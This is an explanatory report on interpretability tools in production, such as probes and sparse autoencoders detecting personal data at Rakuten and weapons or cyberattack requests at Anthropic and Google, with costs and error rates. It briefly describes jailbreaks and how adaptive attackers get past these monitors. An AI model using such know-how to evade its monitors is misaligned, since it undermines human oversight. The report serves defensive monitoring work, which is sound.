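# Interpretability Tools in Commercial and Production Use

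## What internals-based tools are and what counts as deploying one

Interpretability research studies how an AI model produces its output by examining the computation inside it. For years the field mainly produced papers, but some of its methods now run in commercial systems. The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses one to find personal data in messages to its AI agents, and Anthropic and Google have built others to detect users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. Vendors have also offered developers ways to adjust a model's behaviour by changing its internal computation.

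All of these tools need access to the numbers a model computes while it runs, whereas the usual alternatives need only text. A company can instruct a second language model to check each message (a prompted judge) or train a separate model to do so (a fine-tuned classifier).

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In the message "Please send it to 14 Elm Road, Leeds", each word, number and comma might be one token. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. This running total is called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, describes it as the main channel through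 which the parts of the model communicate. The numbers at a given token and layer are the model's activations at that point.

Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, so by the middle of the stack, the activations at "Road" can reflect the number and the name in front of it as well as the word itself. They can't reflect later tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the word "bar", which could mean a pub or a piece of metal. If only later words show which is meant, the activations at "bar" can't settle it. Similarly, at "14" in the example, the message could still turn out to be about 14 people.

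### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Here the property is "this token is part of an address". The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the activations and the w's are the weights, which determine how strongly each activation counts for or against the property. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the model had only three activations per token, and the probe had weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 with b = −1. If the activations at "Road" are 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, the total is 2.0 and the score is 0.88. If those at "send" are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.4, the total is −0.9 and the score is 0.29.

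To turn a score into a decision, the operator sets a threshold and flags every token that scores above it. A threshold of 0.5 flags "Road" but not "send", 0.9 flags neither, and 0.2 flags both. The right threshold depends on the data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four model families and found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a tool was built on and the data it is used on.

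To train a probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts the probe's weights and b until its scores fit the labels. The model does not change. Running the probe takes very little extra computation because the model already computes its activations to answer. Some operators probe a different model from the one that answers the user. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), an account by an interpretability company and its customer, describes probes that read a "sidecar model", a small model that runs beside the main one. Running the sidecar takes extra computation, but it works even when the operator cannot access the main model's activations.

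Many tasks need one result for a whole message, so the tool has to combine the token scores into a single number. Averaging them is simple, but one address in a ten-page letter barely changes the average. Taking the highest score catches the address, but a single stray token can then cause the whole message to be flagged.

An accurate probe shows that information is present in the model's activations, but Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show the model uses it. The probe may even have learned to do the task from its own training examples. This limitation is acceptable for an operator who only wants addresses removed. It matters more for anyone who cites a probe as evidence of how a model reasons, or who counts probing as understanding the model's mechanism.

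### Sparse autoencoders and features

A single activation rarely stands for a single concept. Models represent more concepts than they have activations, so the concepts overlap, and one number may rise for several unrelated subjects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen, with x for the activations, z for the long list and x̂ for the rebuilt version:

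z = f(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The W's and b's are numbers that the SAE learns, and the function f sets small values to zero. Training penalises any gap between x̂ and x and the use of too many non-zero entries at once. No one specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should represent.

Each entry in the long list is a feature. The SAE that Goodfire trained for Rakuten turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, and many research SAEs expand the list further, by a factor of 16 to 128 according to Zhang and colleagues. At the token "Road", one active feature might respond to street names and another to British places. A person or another model names features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them, and these names are guesses that need testing. The list is also incomplete, since the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly and some concepts may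 have no feature of their own.

An SAE probe takes SAE features as its input instead of raw activations, which lets a developer look up what the probe relies on. For example, the developer might find that an address detector puts most of its weight on a feature for street names, which is reassuring, or on a feature for capital letters, in which case it will probably fail on customers who type in lower case. Researchers disagree about whether SAE probes also make fewer mistakes than ordinary probes.

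### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The plainest method adds a vector, a list of numbers as long as the activations:

x̃ = x + α·v

To obtain v for addresses, a developer can average the activations over texts that contain addresses and subtract the average over texts that contain none. The number α sets the strength. A positive value pushes the model's output towards addresses, and a negative one pushes it away.

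A developer can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to fix one feature at a chosen value. The developer then rebuilds the activations and adds back whatever the SAE failed to capture, so that the edit changes only the chosen feature. The remaining layers run on the edited activations. The model's weights don't change, so switching the edit off restores the old behaviour.

Finding a good steering strength takes trial and error. Steering that is too weak has no effect, and steering that is too strong degrades the text. AxBench, the benchmark that Jørgensen and Hansen used, therefore scores steered text on whether the intended concept appears, whether the text is fluent, and whether it still follows the user's instruction. Their improved way of choosing features made SAE steering perform close to a light form of fine-tuning, but asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better.

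### Counting the errors

Suppose the address probe processes 10,000 tokens, of which 200 really belong to addresses. These invented counts show every way it can be right or wrong:

| | Probe flags the token | Probe passes the token | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of an address | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not part of an address | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real address tokens that the probe flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, which is always 100% minus recall, here 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 180 of 278, or about 65%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless tokens that the probe flags, here 98 of 9,800, or 1%.

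F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 75% here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a probe cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

The 1% false positive rate sounds excellent, but the same 98 mistakes bring precision down to 65%. Precision falls further as the target gets rarer. If only 20 of the 10,000 tokens were address tokens, with the same recall and false positive rate, the probe would find 18 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 15%. Misuse of a chatbot is similarly rare, so a false positive rate means little unless we know how common the real cases are. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because the probe in the table is right on 98.8% of tokens, while a probe that never flagged anything would be right on 98%.

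A probe's score also depends on what gets counted. Goodfire scored whole items of personal data, rather than single tokens, in two ways. An exact match requires the probe to flag exactly the right text, while a partial match requires at least half of it. If the address is "14 Elm Road, Leeds" and the probe flags only "Elm Road, Leeds", that counts as a partial match but not an exact one.

Whether missed detections or false alarms matter more depends on what the tool is used for. Goodfire prioritized recall because a missed address lets personal data through. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when setting thresholds for detecting cyberattack requests.

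A cascade reduces the trade-off by running a classifier that uses little compute on every case and passing only the uncertain or suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the first classifier is a probe with two thresholds. It clears cases that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and a language model classifies the rest.

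### Four levels of use

Good error figures do not reveal whether anyone relies on a tool. Four levels of use keep the possible claims apart.

| Level | What happens | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Research demonstration | Researchers run the tool on test data | A described method, test data kept apart from the training data, and a comparison with simpler methods |
| Product on offer | Outsiders can buy or call the tool | Documentation, terms of access, and a working service or download |
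| Shadow deployment | The tool runs on real traffic, and the operator records its decisions without acting on them | The dates, the traffic covered, and the share of it that the tool flagged |
| Live deployment | The tool runs on real traffic, and its decisions take effect | The operator's word on where it runs and what a flag sets off, ideally with results from use and an outside check |

Evidence that a tool has reached one level does not show that it has reached the next. A product on offer may have no customers. A shadow deployment gives good evidence of what the tool costs to run and how often it would interrupt people. It gives weaker evidence of what the tool misses, because nobody has labelled the traffic and the missed cases look like everything else. It also does not show how users behave once the tool starts to block them.

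The word "deployed" in an announcement can cover any of the last three levels. Vendors use it for supplying their software. Goodfire writes in its Series B funding announcement that it will "deploy it forward with our customers", where the second "it" is a platform for designing and monitoring models. This shows that Goodfire offers the platform, but not what any particular customer does with it. Engineers also use the word for trial runs. Seldon's documentation page *Ambassador Shadow* applies "deployment" to a set-up that receives production traffic but has its responses discarded. Often the word means what most readers will assume, that the tool is switched on and its decisions take effect.

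Claims of "production" use need the same care. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call their safeguard for Anthropic's Claude models "production-grade", and the supporting traffic figures come from a month-long shadow deployment. Kramár and colleagues claim live use in public versions of Gemini, but they say only that their findings "informed" that deployment, and their published error rates come from test datasets. Goodfire states directly that Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. The recall figures published with that statement also come from test sets, one of which consists of real Rakuten data.

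Most of the evidence on these tools comes from the companies that build or sell them. Everyone who wrote the Claude paper works at Anthropic, everyone who wrote the Gemini paper works at Google DeepMind, and Goodfire wrote up the Rakuten project with Rakuten. This makes sense because only the operator can see the traffic, but each company also gains from a success story, and outsiders can seldom repeat the measurements. Some of the published findings are easier to believe because they go against the companies' interests. Goodfire reports that a smaller fine-tuned model matched or beat its SAE probes, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt. Cunningham and colleagues also had outside groups, including the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, attack versions of their system. University researchers such as Jørgensen and Hansen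 have no product to sell, but they work on openly available models and their results are research demonstrations.

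## Choosing between a probe, a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted model

A company that wants to detect certain kinds of messages, such as those containing personal data or weapons requests, has five main options. It can write rules, such as a list of banned words or a pattern that matches card numbers. It can fine-tune a classifier or prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge. It can also train a probe, either on the model that answers its users or on a sidecar model. The compute figures below assume models of typical sizes and count each multiplication or addition as one operation.

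| Option | Labelled examples | Operations per token | Added delay | Adding a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and keyword filters | None to build, some to test | Negligible | Negligible | Write a rule |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Often thousands | 8 billion (4-billion-parameter model) | Small | Collect examples and retrain the model |
| Prompted judge | None to build, some to choose the prompt | 140 billion (70-billion-parameter model) | Largest | Edit the instructions |
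| Probe on the served model | Often thousands, sometimes far fewer | 16,000 (one layer) to 377,000 (all layers) | Almost none | Collect examples and fit another probe |
| Probe on a sidecar | As for any probe | 8 billion (4-billion-parameter sidecar) | Small | Collect examples and fit another probe |

Language models now write many of the labelled examples used to train probes and classifiers. For a detector of bioweapons requests, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts generated by Claude models, half of them harmful, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training set and label their test sets. Probes can often manage with less data than a large fine-tuned classifier. McKenzie and colleagues' probes learned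 from fewer examples than a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved its scores. A prompted judge needs no training data, but its prompt needs testing. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompts on each model and found that the choice could change the results greatly, especially for small models.

The delay a tool adds depends on whether it screens the user's message or the model's reply. A small classifier can process the message while the main model starts on it, so the user doesn't have to wait longer for the first word. For replies, a probe adds less delay because it can score each token as the main model produces it, while a separate classifier first has to run the token through its own layers.

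The operator also has to check a probe, and usually refit it, after replacing the model it reads, because the activations change. Rules, separate classifiers, prompted judges and sidecars read only text, so they keep working when the main model changes.

### The cost per token

A linear probe needs two operations per activation, one multiplication and one addition. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of a probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer:

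2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A language model uses each of its parameters about once per token, also with one multiplication and one addition. A classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs:

2 × 4,000,000,000 = 8 billion operations per token

The classifier needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe if Google's Gemma 3 27B has 46 layers and 4,096 activations, as Cunningham and colleagues report. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers and 5,376 activations for the same model. With their figures, the probe needs about 667,000 operations and the classifier still needs 12,000 times as many, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

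The estimate for the classifier leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. By McKenzie and colleagues' formula for Llama-3.1-8B, this adds only about 7% at 4,000 tokens. Their probes read a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B and need about 16,000 operations per token. A fine-tuned or prompted model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion, which is the basis for their claim of a millionfold reduction in computation.

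These figures count only the operations the probe adds. The 27-billion-parameter model in the example performs about 54 billion operations per token to produce the activations. An operator who already runs that model to answer users performs those operations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A company that gets only text from its model's supplier has to run a sidecar instead. A sidecar with 4 billion parameters performs 8 billion operations per token before the probe does anything. A fine-tuned classifier of that size performs the same number, so the 21,000-fold saving disappears.

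A probe that reads a sidecar's middle layer doesn't need the later layers, so the operator can stop the sidecar there and save roughly half the computation. Several probes can also share one run of the sidecar. Ten probes on one 4-billion-parameter sidecar would need little more than 8 billion operations per token, compared with 80 billion for ten separate classifiers of the same size. A single fine-tuned classifier can also give ten scores, but adding an eleventh category means retraining a model that already works for the other ten.

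Using an SAE adds the step of computing its features. For Goodfire's Rakuten SAE, this takes 2 × 4,096 × 32,768, or about 268 million, operations per token. That is about 3% of the operations the sidecar needs, but about 700 times as many as the all-layer probe needs. With many SAE designs, an engineer can compute only the features that the probe uses, which removes most of this computation.

Prompted judges use a lot of compute because they tend to be large and must process their instructions as well as the message. A judge with 300 tokens of instructions and a 100-token message processes 400 tokens, unless it can store and reuse its computation for the instructions. An operator who can add text to the served model's input can use less compute by appending a question such as "is this request harmful?" to the conversation, since the model reuses what it has already computed for the conversation.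 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads the activations after such a question uses about 3% as much compute as the main model.

### Probes against language-model monitors

The savings matter little if the probe misses too much. McKenzie and colleagues tested how well probes detect high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful replies. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect monitor.

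The probes averaged more than 0.91, beating every monitor with 1 billion parameters and several with 8 to 12 billion. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters outperformed the probes, as did a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

The gap is wider when false alarms have to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, each would raise roughly 20 false alarms for every real case it found. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes and most of the other monitors could not work on their own where a false alarm directly affects a user.

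After further training on examples from the test settings, the probes overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. This is weaker evidence for probes than it seems, because McKenzie and colleagues did not train the fine-tuned classifiers on the same extra examples. They also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, which probably made the task easier for every monitor.

Some of the probe's mistakes look like those of a keyword filter. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It also missed prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". Reading activations evidently does not guarantee that a detector responds to meaning rather than wording.

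Cunningham, Peng and colleagues asked how large a separate classifier has to be to match a probe. Their task was to detect requests for bioweapons information, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They compared probes on a Claude 3 Sonnet model with classifiers fine-tuned from smaller models in the same family:

| Detector | Cost relative to the main model | Detection performance |
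|---|---:|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below the smallest classifier tested, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe on each token, with scores smoothed | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% (illustrative) | About equal to a classifier that costs 25% |

The costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential. The first two rows use the same kind of probe on the same activations, so the large difference between them comes from averaging, which works poorly on long prompts. The last row describes an option between a probe and a full classifier, in which the operator retrains a copy of the final layer and leaves the model that answers users unchanged.

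These results have two main weaknesses. The jailbreaks in the test set came from people attacking other classifiers on other models, so nobody attacked the probes directly. The small classifiers could have improved with more training, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

Later work at Anthropic narrowed the gap further. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain weapons information. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly as low a rate as for a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifier did.

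Probes and language models also make different mistakes, so combining them can work better than using either alone. In a cascade, the average compute is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of traffic passed to it. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second stage uses as much as the main model, and the probe passes on 5% of traffic, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's compute. McKenzie and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B performed as well when run on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as when run on every case. Anthropic puts the added compute of its newer cascade at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first version of its classifiers.

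### SAE features or raw activations

A team that chooses a probe also has to choose its input. In theory, if one SAE feature already represents the target concept, a probe trained on SAE features should need few labels and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

*Sieve*, a December 2024 case study by Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, reported an early success for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The software company Benchify used a language model to write tests that feed random inputs to programs, and it wanted the model to avoid regular expressions, a notation for matching text. Better prompts had failed, and so had asking a second model to rewrite the code. The SAE features detected the regular expressions and suppressed them better than directions found with ordinary probes, partly because good training examples were scarce. Benchify did not put the method into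 production, and regular expressions are an unusually clear-cut target.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline appeared on the front page. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared SAE probes with five standard methods on raw activations, ranging from logistic regression, which most linear probes use, to small neural networks. For each SAE probe, they selected up to 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on those. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects features the same way.

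Kantamneni and colleagues then chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, as an engineer might. When they added SAE probes to the options, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on test data fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were few, one class was much rarer than the other, or some labels were deliberately flipped.

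How well SAE probes compare with probes on raw activations depends heavily on which raw-activation methods they are tested against. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that took each feature's highest value across a whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes reading only the last token beat the raw-activation methods on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could read the whole text but the raw-activation methods still read only the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation methods included an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, compares these findings with studies more favourable to SAE probes and concludes that they need not conflict, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers,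 baselines and ways of combining tokens. A buyer who sees an SAE probe beat a "linear probe" should therefore ask which tokens each one read.

SAE probes also did worse under distribution shift, where supporters had expected them to do better. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. That would be a serious failure for a company with customers in several languages.

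Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a task closer to commercial use. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. A linear probe on raw activations scored 0.999. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data, while one on about 20 features fitted it well but did worse on the new attacks. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to put less effort into SAE research.

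One explanation is that the SAE discards useful information. Smith and colleagues compared linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations with probes trained on the originals. AUROC was lower with the reconstructed activations, by about 0.002 on familiar data but 0.048 on the new data. Another possibility is that "harmful request" is not a simple concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it.

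*SynthSAEBench* (2026) helps to separate these explanations because it uses artificial activations built from known features, which an ideal SAE could find. Linear probes trained with labels still reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Imperfect SAEs are therefore at least part of the problem, although artificial data can't show how much of the gap in real models they explain.

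SAE features were most clearly useful in practice for inspecting the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the questions in their dataset were harmless, so a probe could have scored well by looking for punctuation. They fixed the data, which also improved the raw-activation probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by checking which texts an ordinary probe scored highest, so an SAE makes this work easier but isn't essential. However, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and found that classifiers built on SAE features also relied on quirks of particular datasets.

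Goodfire argues that evaluations like these may undervalue SAE probes, because they mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little distribution shift. This is only partly fair, because Kantamneni and colleagues tested both poor labels and shifted data, and Smith and colleagues built their study around unfamiliar attacks. But the poor labels were randomly flipped, and random errors are easier to handle than the systematic errors of synthetic training data. Eight shifted datasets also can't represent every business. The evidence supports starting with raw activations and switching to SAE features only if they work better on the buyer's own data.

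### When each option makes sense

Rules are enough when the target has a fixed form, such as a card number, an account code or the name of an unreleased product. They are also the easiest option to explain to an auditor. They work badly when the target depends on context, since a list of alarming words that includes "emergency" will also flag a question about an emergency exit.

For a new category, a prompted judge is usually the best place to start. The team can change the definition in minutes and work out what it wants to flag before it pays for a training set. At a few thousand messages a day, the extra computation may cost less than an engineer's time. Once people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions, the decisions can serve as training labels for a cheaper tool.

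Fine-tuning makes sense once the definition has settled and the volume has grown, particularly if the company cannot read its main model's activations. It also works well when accuracy matters more than computation and the team has plenty of labelled data. The classifier does not depend on the main model, so the company can change suppliers without rebuilding it.

A probe on the served model is most attractive to companies that run their own models and want to check every token of every conversation. It suits cases where a flag triggers a second check, because most probes have published error rates too high for them to block users on their own. A company that expects determined attackers should test the probe against people trying to defeat it, since good results on old jailbreaks are weak evidence that it will catch new ones.

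A sidecar makes sense in fewer cases, when the main model is closed and the company wants many detectors, expects to add more, or needs to inspect the features behind a decision. For a single stable category, the company should first fine-tune a model of the same size as the sidecar and check whether the probe does better, since Goodfire's SAE probes for Rakuten did not outperform even a smaller fine-tuned model.

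## Detecting personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents

Rakuten's customers type names, addresses and phone numbers into messages to its AI agents, some of which rely on models run by other companies. In 2024, Rakuten and Goodfire began working on a way to remove these details before messages are passed on. According to Goodfire's customer story *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, the aim is to keep customers' personal data from reaching outside model providers.

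The detector had to check every message, so its running costs had to be low. It also needed very high recall and had to work in English and Japanese. In Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Mark Bissell of Goodfire explained that the team could test the detector on real customers' messages but not train on them. Goodfire therefore trained it on examples written by a language model.

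Bissell added that Rakuten needed a label for each token because it wanted to remove the personal data and keep the rest of the message. Reading tokens separately also makes the data easier to find. *Speculative Probing* (2026) trained probes on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to tell whether a document of about 2,000 tokens contained personal data. A probe that compressed the whole document into one list of numbers was right 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two methods that kept track of position were right every time. However, the test was small, with only 100 documents, and easy, because whole passages of personal data were pasted into unrelated text.

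### One message, step by step

Suppose a customer writes a 200-token complaint about a lost parcel, which includes the words "please call Yuki Tanaka on 090-1234-5678 after six".

The software first cuts the message into chunks of at most 128 tokens, each repeating the last 32 tokens of the previous one. The first chunk here covers tokens 1 to 128, and the second covers tokens 97 to 200. Llama's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the phone number takes up seven tokens, say 126 to 132. The first chunk ends in the middle of the number, but the second contains all of it and the 29 tokens before it. Goodfire keeps the chunks short because activations tend to grow as the text gets longer, which can make a probe less accurate. On a long message, the overlap adds about a third to the computation, because the software processes 128 tokens for every 96 it advances.

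Each chunk then goes through the sidecar, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the software saves the activations at the end of layer 12 of 32. At "090", these are 4,096 numbers that reflect the token itself and everything before it in the chunk, including "please call Yuki Tanaka on", which makes it fairly clear that a phone number is coming. In Japanese, such clues often come later. In "Tanaka-san", the honorific that marks Tanaka as a person follows the name, so the activations at "Tanaka" cannot reflect it.

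Goodfire had trained the SAE on English and Japanese web text. The SAE converts each token's activations into 32,768 features and keeps only the most active ones across the chunk. At "090", the active features might include one for phone numbers, one for requests to get in touch and one for digits in general.

The last component is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether the phone-number feature is above a certain level, and outputs one of five labels: name, address, phone, email or none. The forest combines these outputs, so if 80 of 100 trees output "phone" for the token "090", 15 output "none" and 5 output "address", the token gets the label "phone".

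If every label is right, the software can send "please call [name] on [phone] after six" to an outside model without any personal data leaving Rakuten. The sidecar has to finish before the software sends the message, so the customer waits for both the sidecar and the answer. Bissell's remark that a probe adds no real delay is true of the probe itself, but the 8-billion-parameter model that has to run first does add delay.

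Bissell said the way the tokenizer handles Japanese text also led to many bugs. Japanese has no spaces between words, and a tokenizer can split one rare character into several tokens, so the tokens the forest flags may not line up with the characters the software has to remove.

### Results on synthetic and real messages

Goodfire compared the SAE probe with several alternatives trained on the same synthetic messages. Some were probes on the sidecar's raw activations, the best of which used XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Goodfire also trained two attention probes, one on raw activations and one on SAE features. The last alternative was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which did not use the sidecar. DeBERTa is an older type of language model that labels text rather than writing it, and the one Goodfire used was considerably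 smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

The first of three test sets contained synthetic messages like those in the training data. The second mixed these with synthetic messages that imitated Rakuten's real traffic in formatting and in how often each kind of personal data appears. The third contained real messages from Rakuten's customers, which varied more in format and length than the training data.

Goodfire counted exact and partial matches on whole items. For a partial match, a detector must flag at least half of the item, but it can label it as any of the four kinds of personal data. For example, a detector that flags only "090-1234" in the customer's phone number and labels it an address gets a partial match.

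Neither score measures exactly what Rakuten cares about, which is whether personal data leaks. A partial match can leave "-5678" in the message. If the detector removes one word too many, the result fails as an exact match even though nothing leaks. The partial score is still useful for finding the worst failures, because an item without even a partial match goes through mostly intact.

The SAE probe had better recall than all the raw-activation probes, including the attention probes, and the gap was widest on the real messages. The raw-activation probes lost much more of their accuracy than the SAE probe did when they moved from synthetic to real data. The attention probes held up better than the other raw-activation probes, but still did worse than the SAE probe after Goodfire tried many settings and several designs.

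DeBERTa, a smaller, conventional model, did as well as the SAE probe on exact matches and better on partial matches. The SAE probe therefore let more items through mostly intact, which is a disadvantage for a customer whose first requirement is to miss nothing. DeBERTa may have benefited from processing text in both directions, since it can use the "san" after "Tanaka" when it labels the name.

Some of the SAE probe's advantage over probes on raw activations could come from the choice of classifier. Goodfire tried logistic regression, the standard linear probe, but the published comparison covers only tree-based and attention probes. Each split in a decision tree uses one input. That suits SAE features, where one input may correspond to one concept, better than raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many inputs. XGBoost was the best classifier Goodfire tried on raw activations,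 but the best classifier on synthetic messages might not be the best on real ones.

### The 96% and the 500-fold saving

Goodfire's probe on a Llama model reached an F1 of 96%, while the same model reached only 51% when prompted to find the personal data itself. Goodfire presents this as evidence that a model's activations can hold a lot of information that prompting does not bring out.

The comparison between the probe and the prompted model changes two things at once. The probe reads activations, and it has also learned from labelled examples what counts as an address and where one begins and ends. The prompted model had only its instructions, and it had to write out its findings as text, which can lower the score of even a strong model. Uppala (2026) tested several personal-data detectors in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*. He asked GPT-4o to list every piece of personal data, then searched the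 original text for each string. GPT-4o was the best of the detectors on medical questions, but did much worse than a small trained model on data with regular formats. Uppala suggests that GPT-4o often got the exact boundaries wrong, but he did not test this.

The published results don't isolate the value of reading activations, which would require comparing the probe with Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the same synthetic messages. The closest published comparison is DeBERTa, which was trained on those messages without the sidecar's activations and had recall at least as high as the probe's. Most of the gap between 51% and 96% may therefore come from training. Goodfire notes that fine-tuning can succeed at this task.

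In the research post, Goodfire reports that its probe is 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompted judges that performed about as well. The lower figure is for GPT-5 Mini and the upper one is for Claude Opus 4.1, a much larger model. The customer story gives the range as 15 to 500 times and does not explain the difference. Most companies should expect savings near the lower end, since few would pay for Opus 4.1 to find phone numbers if a small model does it equally well. Both judges are also models from 2025, so the ratios are a poor guide to what a company would save today.

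Neither range includes DeBERTa, the cheaper alternative. Even if Rakuten stops the sidecar after layer 12, those layers need roughly 5 billion operations per token. The SAE adds 268 million, and the overlap between chunks raises the total by up to a third. The largest published DeBERTa has 1.5 billion parameters and needs about 3 billion operations per token, and most versions are far smaller. For these four kinds of personal data, the probe costs less than a prompted judge but more than a fine-tuned classifier.

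### Why Goodfire recommended the SAE probe anyway

Goodfire answers this objection and concedes that in some settings a company should simply fine-tune a model. Its main argument for probes is that Rakuten can later add more to the same sidecar at little extra cost, without retraining a model that already works. This is a good reason if Rakuten adds more detectors, but the published account covers only one, with four categories, so the saving is still a prediction.

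Goodfire also argues that engineers can inspect the features an SAE probe uses. According to the research post, early work found that the features behind the Rakuten probe were very easy to interpret, but Goodfire left those results out. They might have shown whether the probe relied on quirks of the synthetic messages.

### Why SAE features may have helped here

The result surprised Goodfire, because most earlier studies had found no such advantage for SAE probes. It offers four possible reasons:

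- The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies.
- Goodfire's SAE had only 8 times as many features as activations, whereas most earlier ones had 32 times as many. A larger SAE tends to split one concept across several features, and a probe with little training data may then learn only some of them.
- The earlier studies classified whole prompts, while this probe labels each token.
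- Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

The published experiments give some support to the last of these. On messages similar to the training data, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes in Japanese and in mixed Japanese and English, but not in English alone. The comparison is rough because the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE.

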